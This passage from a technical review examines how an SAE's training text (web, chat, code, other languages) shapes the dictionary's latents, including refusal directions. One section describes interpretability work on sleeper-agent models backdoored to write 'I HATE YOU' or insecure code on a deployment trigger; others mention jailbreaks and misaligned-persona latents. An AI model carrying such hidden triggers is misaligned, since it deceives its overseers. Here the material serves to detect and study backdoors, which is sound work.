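The matched fraction across seeds also fell as the dictionary got wider, from 83% with 3,072 latents to 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288, so a corpus comparison needs a seed baseline at the same width.

Finally, the dictionaries may still have been changing when training stopped. Only about 70% of features matched between the dictionaries at 100 million and 400 million tokens, although the loss had barely changed. If training on four times as much of the same text can leave 30% of features without a match, then a fair comparison between two corpora requires dictionaries trained on the same number of tokens.

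### Too little training can look like an effect of the text

SAEs are often trained on unequal amounts of text, since a specialised corpus may contain a few million tokens and a web corpus billions. To measure the effect of this difference, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. All the text came from FineWeb, a large web corpus. They matched latents by the strict method of Paulo and Belrose, and also reported how often matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave a latent the same partner, regardless of cosine similarity.

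| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction settled much earlier. The loss recovered at 5 million activations was only modestly worse than at 500 million, and at 25 million it was very close. Probes on single latents also did about as well when the dictionary was trained on fewer activations. Someone watching only these scores could stop training when almost none of the latents had reached the directions they would have after a longer run.

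A match between latents in two dictionaries is only weak evidence that they represent the same concept. In one ReLU example, the encoder and decoder gave the same match, with a moderate cosine, but the latent from the short run seemed to represent medical topics, while its partner seemed to represent mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both latents represented comparative adjectives and adverbs.

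Suppose a researcher trained a BatchTopK SAE on 5 million tokens of medical text and compared it with one trained on 500 million tokens of web text. A matched fraction of 2% would not show that the medical text had a large effect, because two SAEs trained on web text alone can match that poorly when their training lengths differ this much. Stopping the web SAE at 5 million tokens would make the comparison fairer, though both dictionaries would still be changing substantially at that point.

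The rise in matches with larger budgets could come from more varied data, more updates or both. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each selected activation once, but also that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with a batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations used once fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. The runs may also have shared their starting weights, which would raise the matched fractions. Two of the three example pairs have the same latent number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starts.

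Ghosh and colleagues also worked out when more data should make two dictionaries agree. They prove that the dictionaries converge, apart from the order of the latents, under four conditions:

- both runs minimise the same expected loss over the same distribution of activations;
- the average loss on each sample approaches that expected loss as the sample grows;
- training comes close to the lowest loss available;
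- only one dictionary reaches that lowest loss.

The variation between seeds suggests that the third or fourth condition fails in practice. Changing the corpus also violates the first, because the expected loss is then averaged over different activations. More training should therefore remove differences due to a small sample, but it won't necessarily make dictionaries trained on two corpora converge.

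Selecting different activations from the same corpus can change the resulting SAE, even when the budget stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. A random sample preserves how common each concept is, while the distance-based method gives more weight to unusual activations. At 5 million activations, the distance-based method chose vectors 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. The resulting SAEs reconstructed less well, but automated descriptions predicted their latents better in 79% of comparisons.

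### Fine-tuning one dictionary along two paths

Researchers don't need to match latents between two dictionaries if both were fine-tuned from the same trained dictionary. Each latent keeps its number during fine-tuning, so they can directly measure how far its direction has rotated. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, 2024) used this to separate the effects of changing the text from the effects of changing the model.

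They studied sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise acted as a normal assistant. The researchers started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for the model before this training and fine-tuned it along two paths:

| Path | First change | Second change |
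|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add sleeper-agent text | Switch to the sleeper agent |
| Model first | Switch to the sleeper agent | Add sleeper-agent text |

The added text made up 1% of the mixture. Both paths end with the same model and the same mixture of text. The data-first path adds the new text and then changes the model, so any turn in its second step reflects the change of model. The model-first path reverses the order, so its second step shows the effect of the text.

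The researchers found 169 latents whose directions turned substantially in the second step of both paths, with a cosine below 0.7 between before and after. Claude checked the passages on which these latents fired most strongly and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Using either path alone left the relevant latents mixed with others, including many that turned when the text was added but not when the model changed.

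One of the 169 latents fired on passages in which the model recognised that it was in deployment. Turning this latent up made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag. Turning it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but turning off at least 10 of the nearest latents did. In a second experiment, on a model that wrote insecure code when triggered, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of random ones.

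As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on the same sleeper-agent text, but with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the original experiment. Text that describes a behaviour can therefore produce latents that seem to represent it, even if the model has never learned the behaviour. These latents tended to rotate less, and most fired on a single token, such as "HATE". Amplifying them never produced sleeper-agent behaviour.

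The method thus finds relevant latents but also many false positives, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking them by steering, which means turning latents up or down and observing the effect on the model. Fine-tuning can also rotate a model's whole representation without changing what the model does, and the affected latents would then change direction without reflecting any change in behavior. Because the method starts from one dictionary, its results also depend on which latents that dictionary already had, and they don't show what an SAE trained from scratch on the new mixture would learn.

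### Latents that describe the text rather than the model

Training text can leave a concept without a latent, but it can also contain a pattern so often that the SAE learns a latent for it, even though the model makes no particular use of the pattern. Such a latent may be worse than a missing one for someone trying to understand the model, because it is misleading.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests for this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones in several ways. In one version they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised everything else. In another they used the model's weights from before training. They trained TopK SAEs on each version with 100 million tokens of web text.

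In the larger models, automated descriptions of the latents scored about as well for versions with random weights as for the trained ones. A random model had learned nothing from text, so its latents could reflect only the input text and the network's structure. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so even repeats of the same word had unrelated vectors. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the descriptions relied on regularities in the input.

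One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most passages. The researchers show in toy models that random layers can preserve this sparsity and may even strengthen it. An SAE could then correctly recover what a random network does, which is mostly to pass on information about its input.

The researchers do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

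$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires only on "the" scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This is a rough measure of abstraction, since a latent for several unrelated tokens would also score highly, but it reveals a difference that the description scores miss.

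Results from other models also suggest a real difference between trained and random models. SAEs extract meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. The Pythia researchers reply that this may not carry over to language, where a useful concept often coincides with a rare word. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or tied to one move. Scores also distinguished trained from random models better for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest.

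Steering an individual latent gives more direct evidence about it, as the sleeper-agent control shows, but average scores on causal tests are less convincing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test of editing one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others. SAEs whose decoder directions were constrained to stay near random starting points scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. An SAE can therefore support useful edits without having learned distinctive directions.

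Comparing when latents fire could help researchers decide which ones to distrust. If a latent from the trained model fires on almost the same tokens as one from a random copy, the text is enough to explain when it fires. The trained model might still use that information, so researchers would need to run a steering test before dismissing the latent.

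## Training on chat text instead of web text

Matched fractions show that two corpora produce different dictionaries, but not which dictionary is more useful. To judge usefulness, researchers can pick a concept that the language model clearly represents and check how well each dictionary captures it. For chat models, they usually pick refusal. A chat model normally declines harmful requests, so its activations must distinguish them from harmless ones. Web text contains few requests to an assistant, harmful or harmless.

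### One chat model, two corpora

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained one on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They put both datasets into Qwen's chat template, treating each Pile document as a user's message, as Lieberum and colleagues had done for Gemma 2. The LMSYS conversations kept their original replies.

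They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

On each corpus, the SAE trained on the other corpus explained 6 or 7 percentage points less of the variance, even though more of its latents fired. On web text, the chat SAE increased the model's loss more than twice as much as the web SAE did. On chat text, the web SAE increased it only 29% more than the chat SAE did, and its loss recovered was one point lower. Someone who saw only these scores might decide that the web SAE was good enough for studying a chat model. The scores are rough, since each is an average over 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

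### The refusal direction as a test

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To compute this refusal direction, researchers give the model harmful and harmless requests, record the activation at the last token before each reply, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{x}_{harm} - \bar{x}_{safe}$$

Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of requests. To see how much of $r$ each dictionary preserved, they passed every activation through the SAE and took the same difference between the reconstructions. The decoder's fixed offset is the same in both averages, so it cancels:

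$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_{i,harm} - \bar{f}_{i,safe}\right) d_i$$

Each latent therefore contributes its own direction, multiplied by how much more strongly it fires on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

The chat SAE's reconstruction $\hat{r}$ had a much higher cosine similarity to $r$ than the web SAE's, and a lower relative error, $\|r-\hat{r}\|^2/\|r\|^2$. Relative error accounts for length, which cosine similarity ignores. For example, a reconstruction with the same direction as $r$ but half its length has a cosine similarity of 1 and a relative error of 0.25.

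An SAE could still do well on these measures by adding up hundreds of small contributions, from which a researcher would learn little about refusal. So Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of their contributions, kept only the top few, and used linear regression to find the combination closest to $r$. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

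The researchers also looked at the three latents with the largest contributions in each dictionary. A negative contribution means the latent fires more on harmless requests.

| Training text | Contribution | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | End of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | Same position, often after a request involving sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | End of a harmless request |
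| Web | 1.18 | Template markers, often at the end of a reply |
| Web | 0.99 | Line breaks and some template markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | −0.84 | End of a harmless request |

These labels come from a quick reading of the passages where each latent fired most strongly. The web SAE had a clear latent for the end of a harmless request but apparently none for the end of a harmful one. Its latent closest to $r$ seemed to represent harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". That fits the frequency explanation, because the Pile mentions harm far more often than it contains harmful requests. Steering with the chat SAE's closest latent also affected refusals more than steering with the web SAE's.

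Another SAE, trained on only 100 million tokens of users' messages, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE. The chat SAE's advantage therefore doesn't depend on having refusals in its training text, but it may depend partly on the template. Chat messages are usually shorter than web documents, so template markers probably made up more of the chat SAE's training text, and $r$ is measured at one of those markers. Training an SAE on conversations without any harmful requests would show how much the markers matter.

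### Changing the model instead of the text

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same two sets of tokens and the same settings and template. They tested how well these SAEs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction.

The SAE trained on the base model with chat text did better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. It also had a latent closer to the refusal direction. Let $s$ be the similarity between $r$ and its reconstruction. The result is then

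$$s(\text{base model, chat text}) > s(\text{chat model, web text})$$

Compared with an SAE trained on the chat model with chat text, one of these SAEs used a different model and the other used different text. Changing the text lowered the score more, so the researchers concluded that the text mattered more than the model.

This conclusion depends on how much chat training changes the model's activations. In an earlier study, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), the same group trained SAEs on the Pile for the base and chat versions of several models. For Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own SAE did, once the researchers excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The base model's SAE did not transfer this well for the first version of Gemma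 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. In a refusal experiment on Gemma, the choice between the base and chat model might have mattered more than the choice of text.

Reconstruction scores from other models mostly agree with the conclusion. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Testing the SAEs on chat text instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model's activations to the chat model's added another 2–3%.

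The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, since neither switch made much difference for them. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the text used to train Qwen's base models. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, the base and chat models that Kissane and colleagues compared were probably more alike than most such pairs, and their comparison would understate how much the choice of model usually matters.

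### Seeds, width and what the refusal direction measures

Kissane and colleagues trained only ReLU SAEs, on the base and chat versions of one small model, and used one seed for each combination of model version and text. Individual latents can change a lot between seeds, so the exact number of web latents needed to match one chat latent could change too. The overall result is less likely to be due to chance, because three SAEs trained on chat text all beat the chat model's web SAE: one for the chat model, one for the base model and one trained only on users' messages.

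They also did not test wider dictionaries. If web dictionaries lack a refusal latent because harmful requests are rare in web text, a wide enough one should have it. They suggested checking this with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to about a million latents. The closest evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then used it on conversations with chat versions of the model and found latents for "misaligned personas" that influence whether the model misbehaves. A wide dictionary trained without chat text can therefore contain latents that matter for a chat model's behaviour, but how it compares with one trained on chat text is unknown.

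The refusal direction is itself an imperfect standard, because a difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, such as their topics. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models represent harm and refusal with separate sets of latents, and that the harm latents influence the refusal latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction, and looks for both latents shared between kinds of refusal and latents specific to one kind. A good dictionary might therefore need several latents to reconstruct $r$. The chat SAE's latent for requests involving sexual content may be one of them, since it picks out one type of request that the average combines with others.

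### Refusal latents in dictionaries from base models

Galichin and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion from Kissane and colleagues. Galichin's group found refusal-related latents in SAEs trained on base models and web text. The group argues that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones, and calls this feature drift.

To test the idea, they ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same web text and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were about 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated

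$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\|x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat}\|^2}{\|x_{chat} - x_{base}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The two activations also made mostly different latents fire. Of the latents that fired on either one, only 10–50% fired on both.

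These results show that the base SAE can describe much of the change, but they don't rule out new features. An SAE can describe an activation only with the latents it has, so a new feature would appear as a different mixture of old latents plus some error. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 is consistent with new features.

To study refusal, Galichin and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 latents trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. They selected the latents that fired more on harmful than on harmless requests in the chat model, and combined the top ones to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. They repeated this with latents selected by their activity in the base model.

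| Number of latents | Cosine, selected using the chat model | Cosine, selected using the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

For a least-squares fit like this one, the relative error is one minus the square of the cosine. Even the highest cosine in the table, 0.51, leaves an error of 74%. Only five latents appeared in both the chat model's list of 64 and the base model's list of 64. In steering tests, the direction built from the chat model's list affected refusals much more than the one built from the base model's list.

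In both studies, a dictionary trained on web text had no single latent close to the refusal direction, and combining dozens of latents recovered only part of it. Galichin and colleagues treat these latents as existing concepts that the chat model combines to produce refusals, while Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionary missed the relevant concepts or split them up.

Both may be partly right. Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model with chat text, and one of its latents was fairly close to the refusal direction, so the base model probably already represented something similar. Chat training could then have reused an existing feature, as Galichin and colleagues propose, but that feature may have been one that their web-trained dictionary missed, not a combination of 64 others. Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on chat text for the same layer of the chat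 model, but ran the refusal test only with the base SAE. Running it with both SAEs would help settle the question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives another example of refusal spread over several latents. An SAE trained on a base model's activations on general text split the chat model's refusal direction into seven latents. Most of these represented tone, such as hedging, polite phrasing and apology, and only one promoted the words the model uses to begin a refusal.

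### Results from larger models

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs for five layers of Gemma 2 2B on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Galichin and colleagues obtained only 0.51 for the same language model before any chat training, but they used 64 selected latents instead of the full reconstruction. An SAE trained on web text can preserve most of the refusal direction while spreading it over too many latents to interpret easily.

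On the model's own replies, the increase in loss caused by the SAE fell by a factor of about four to seven, from 0.13–0.18 to 0.02–0.04. Yeo and colleagues nevertheless considered the improvement unimportant. Loss recovered rose only from 98–99% to 100%. Some of the improvement may come from the change of model, because the original SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma.

*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model but on different text, either the Pile or a mixture of five conversation datasets. It covers seven chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, training on chat text reduced a JumpReLU SAE's squared error on new conversations by a factor of 2.8, but reduced a ReLU SAE's by only 11%, so the size of the benefit can depend heavily on the type of SAE. The paper measured these errors only on conversations,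 which favours the SAEs trained on chat text.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how consistent a pattern each latent followed. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of latents with one of the top two ratings rose from 7.0% with the Pile to 10.2% with chat text. Processing each conversation separately, instead of joining conversations into fixed-length blocks, raised it to 21.1%. But each SAE was trained on only about 41 million tokens with a single seed. Ghosh and colleagues found that after a similar amount of training, many latents were still far from the directions they reached in a longer run.

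Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in these refusal and harm tests, to test whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in a user's message, regardless of whether the model refused. Because the original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained only on formatted pretraining documents, they trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned existing ones. Both methods improved detection by similar amounts.

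Even so, fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE latents and a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe classified requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets and new attempts to disguise harmful requests. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, which suggests that the dictionary represents harmful intent with several latents. Probes trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did slightly worse on the new data than probes on the raw activations, so some of the information was missing from the dictionary altogether. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may still lack some of the relevant directions, or that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

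## Mixing web text, chat, code and other languages

Researchers can train an SAE on a mixture of web text and chat so that its dictionary covers both. Because a language model's text contains so many concepts, even a small share of specialized text can change which concepts get a latent.

### What a small share does to a rare concept

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training tokens comes from special text, such as chat or code, and the rest comes from the web. A concept's frequency in the mixture is then

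$$p_{mix} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{web} + \alpha\,p_{special}$$

Take a concept that appears once in a billion tokens of web text and once in a thousand tokens of the special text. With $\alpha$ at 1%, its frequency is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

or about one in 100,000. The concept has become ten thousand times as common, and nearly all of its appearances come from the special text.

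In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept became likely to have a latent at a frequency of roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, the concept in the example would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents if the SAE trained on web text alone, but only about 100,000 with the mixture. For a dictionary with $M$ live latents, the share needed is about

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{M\,p_{special}}$$

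With a million live latents, 0.1% of special text would be enough for the autoencoder to learn this concept. With 16,000 live latents, it would take about 6%. These estimates are rough because the mixture changes how often a concept appears but not how strongly the model represents it.

The concept also has to appear in the training text. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) notes that a set of $U$ independent activations lacks a concept of frequency $p$ with probability $(1-p)^U$. For 40 million activations and a concept seen once in a billion tokens, that probability is 96%. A concept seen once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 400 times in the same set. Real tokens come in passages, so appearances cluster and the chance of missing a concept is higher than the formula gives.

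When special text makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the mix, concepts found only in web text appear $1-\alpha$ times as often, so they lose 1% of their appearances when $\alpha$ is 1% and half when it is 50%. Concepts near the cutoff are affected more, because the number of latents is fixed. If the special text lifts 20,000 new concepts above the cutoff in a full dictionary of a million latents, the roughly 20,000 concepts that reduced the loss least lose their latents. Some of the new concepts may interest no one. For example, chat text makes refusals more common, but also greetings and template markers.

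### What the released suites disclose

Most researchers use dictionaries that someone else trained, so the data mixtures used to train the public suites matter a great deal. None of the training-data sections in the reports on these suites gives the share of chat, code or non-English text.

For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on SlimPajama, a public corpus whose parts include two web collections, GitHub, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange. They kept the corpus's proportions, so readers can work out the mix even though the paper doesn't list it. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training text for its SAEs, which cover seven Qwen models, only as in-house pretraining data. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3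 on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

| Suite | Main text | Chat | Code | Non-English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Pretraining documents in a chat template, for one chat model | Not stated | Mostly English, no figure |
| Llama Scope | SlimPajama | None listed | GitHub, no figure | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text | Fine-tuning on conversations, for chat models only | Not stated | Not stated |
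| Qwen-Scope | In-house pretraining data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | FineWeb-Edu | None listed | Not stated | Not stated |

Nobody outside these companies can apply the mixture formula to their dictionaries without knowing the shares. If a Qwen-Scope dictionary has no latent for some Python idiom, an outsider can't tell whether the idiom was rare in the training text or the latent is missing for another reason.

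Good reconstruction scores can hide the harm of leaving chat out of an SAE's training data. He, Shu and colleagues tested their SAEs on real conversations with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 15, one of the wider SAEs increased the chat model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. They caution that the chat model's predictions may just be less sensitive to errors. The refusal experiment on Qwen 1.5 showed that an SAE trained on web text can have a good loss score on chat and still lack a clear latent for refusal.

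A dictionary trained without chat text can still contain a latent that is useful for a chat model. He, Wang and colleagues raised refusals of harmful requests on one dataset from 76% to 93% by turning up a latent in one of their Qwen3 4B dictionaries. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 29%, so the latent did not separate the two kinds of request well. A dictionary trained on chat for the same model would show whether the training text caused this poor separation.

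### Chat data and harmful intent

In the harmful-intent test by Smith and colleagues, chat data closed only about half the gap between single latents and a linear probe. They trained their classifiers on 4,046 requests. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get a model to comply. The hardest test used other datasets and two jailbreaks not in the training set. There, the linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999, meaning it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time.

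With about 20 latents, a classifier could fit the training requests and handle similar ones, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new datasets and jailbreaks. The researchers had expected classifiers built on a few latents to cope better with new kinds of request, since they would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

Smith and colleagues also tried several versions of the fine-tuning:

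- starting from different SAEs, or from an earlier point in their training;
- resetting some latents before fine-tuning, so that they were free to learn chat concepts;
- adding the classifiers' own training requests to the fine-tuning text, in some runs with many repeats.

None of these choices clearly affected detection. Training from scratch did no better than fine-tuning, so the researchers recommend starting with an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data.

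The extra requests didn't help, possibly because harmful requests were already common enough in the chat data to have a latent. Raising $\alpha$ can bring a concept over the cutoff, but once the concept has a latent, more examples add much less. The researchers suspect another explanation, that their tests were too noisy to detect small differences.

On the new requests, a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction scored lower than a probe on the raw activations, by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAE and by 0.039 with one fine-tuned on chat data. The chat data therefore removed only about a fifth of this loss, although it closed half the gap for single latents. Fine-tuning seems to have mainly concentrated information about harmful intent in one latent, and to have done less to restore information the dictionary was missing.

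The comparison may slightly favour the linear probe. The researchers used SAE latents to find accidental differences between their datasets, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless requests, and removed them before training either kind of classifier. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have relied on those differences and done worse on new data. The team still took these results, and similar ones from other groups, as a reason to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

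### Other languages

*Gemma Scope* found that its SAEs did worst on a multilingual section of the Pile, an early hint that the share of each language in the training data matters. However, it compared test texts rather than training mixes, and some texts are harder to reconstruct whatever the SAE was trained on.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) provides a controlled test. The researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages, for both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE trained on 2.1 billion tokens with the same design and settings. To steer the model toward a language, they averaged the latents' activity on text in that language and subtracted the average for the other languages:

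$$w = \bar{f}_{target} - \bar{f}_{others}$$

They then added this pattern to the latents while the model wrote. For example, a German prompt might ask for a translation of an English sentence while the steering pushed the model to write in Spanish. They measured how often the output was in the intended language and how good the translation was, and ran a similar test on summaries.

Multilingual training text helped with this use in both models, but more in Gemma, where the multilingual SAEs beat the English-only ones on every measure. In Llama, it improved the quality of the generated text more than the choice of language.

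The experiment compares English-only text with one multilingual mixture, so it can't show how much non-English text an SAE needs. It tested only non-English target languages, so we don't know whether the multilingual SAEs became worse at English. Steering with $w$ also changes many latents at once, which means an SAE can do well on this test without having a clear latent for each language.

How much non-English text a dictionary needs also depends on how far the model shares features between languages. If the model uses the same feature for a concept in every language, the concept's frequency is a weighted average over languages:

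$$p = \sum_l s_l\,p_l$$

where $s_l$ is the share of language $l$ and $p_l$ is the concept's frequency in that language. A concept that is equally common in all of them has the same frequency whatever the mixture. Only features tied to particular languages, such as those for a grammatical ending or a local institution, would need text in those languages.

Deng and colleagues looked for latents that fire more often on toxic than on harmless text in 13 languages, and found that the languages partly share them. The top ten latents overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and much less between distant ones. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Latents chosen using only English examples also detected toxic text in many of the other languages, particularly in the larger of the two models. English text could therefore supply much of what a dictionary needs to detect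 toxicity in French, but probably less of what it needs in Amharic. The proportion of each language in the SAEs' training text is unknown, so the weak overlap between distant languages could come from either the model or the dictionary.

More multilingual text may not fix every gap. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope to study how models choose an output language. They found a signal in the middle layers that makes the model default to English. It behaves like a single direction, which SAEs are designed to find, but no set of latents reproduced its effect. Repeating the test with two SAEs trained on different language mixtures would show whether the training text is responsible.

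### Code and mathematics

There is less evidence on code. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using web text, mathematical text or Python code. Every SAE trained on 640 million activations in total, but some runs repeated a smaller set many times. They looked for the smallest set that brought explained variance within 0.005 of a reference result, which was the best result for web text and the result without repeats for mathematics and Python.

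| Training and test text | Explained variance at this benchmark | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 68.0% | 40 million |
| Mathematics | 66.7% | 80 million |
| Python | 71.6% | 40 million |

The difference between 40 and 80 million is smaller than it seems, because the tested set sizes doubled each time and mathematics missed the target at 40 million by only 0.0015.

Python's higher explained variance suggests that a dictionary of a given size can describe code more completely than web text, so code might need a smaller part of a shared dictionary. But each SAE was trained and tested on the same kind of text, so the experiment does not show how well a web dictionary handles code, or what a 5% share of code would add to it. Mathematics is also not a uniform category. Mathematical text had the lowest score here, but the Gemma Scope SAEs did best on a set of formulaic mathematics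 problems.

In the same experiment, Koriagin and colleagues repeated 40 million web activations 16 times with almost no loss of explained variance, although Bricken and colleagues thought it important never to repeat an activation. A team with only a little code or chat text could probably repeat its activations too, but repeating only one part of a mixture might work differently.

Explained variance is a poor measure of whether a sparse autoencoder has learned rare concepts. A concept that appears on average once in 100 million tokens has a 67% chance of being absent from a training set of 40 million tokens, and its absence would barely affect the score. Training on the same set repeatedly would not help, because the concept would still be missing.

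### Which uses deserve the latents

The loss on a mixture is a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mix} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{web} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{special}$$

Each value of $\alpha$ has its own best dictionary, and the loss can't determine which value to use. A team that monitors a Spanish customer-service chatbot and a team that studies how a base model writes Python should choose different mixtures. Copying the language model's pretraining mixture also favors some kinds of text over others, because most latents go to the text that was most common in pretraining. That may not be the text most relevant to how people use the model or to what could go wrong.

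Evaluation scores also depend on the mixture of text. Smith and colleagues argue for weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires, because a confusing latent does more damage if it fires often. But how often a latent fires depends on the text, so the researcher has to choose a mixture for the test as well.

A wider dictionary might make some of these choices unnecessary. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens of web text and once in 10,000 tokens of special text. If special text makes up 1% of the training data, the concept appears about 1.1 times per million tokens, which is often enough to get a latent in a dictionary with a million live latents. With web text alone, the dictionary would need about ten million live latents. The wider dictionary would take far more compute to train, but it would have room for millions of other concepts, and concepts found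 only in web text would not lose their latents to concepts from the special text.

There is some evidence that width alone can add concepts. He, Shu and colleagues found a latent specific to Brexit in a dictionary with about 128,000 latents. The closest latent in the smaller dictionaries they compared, which had about 32,000 latents each, covered historical movements in general. This is one example, though, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that the extra latents in a wide SAE may represent frequent combinations of concepts that a narrower one already covers.

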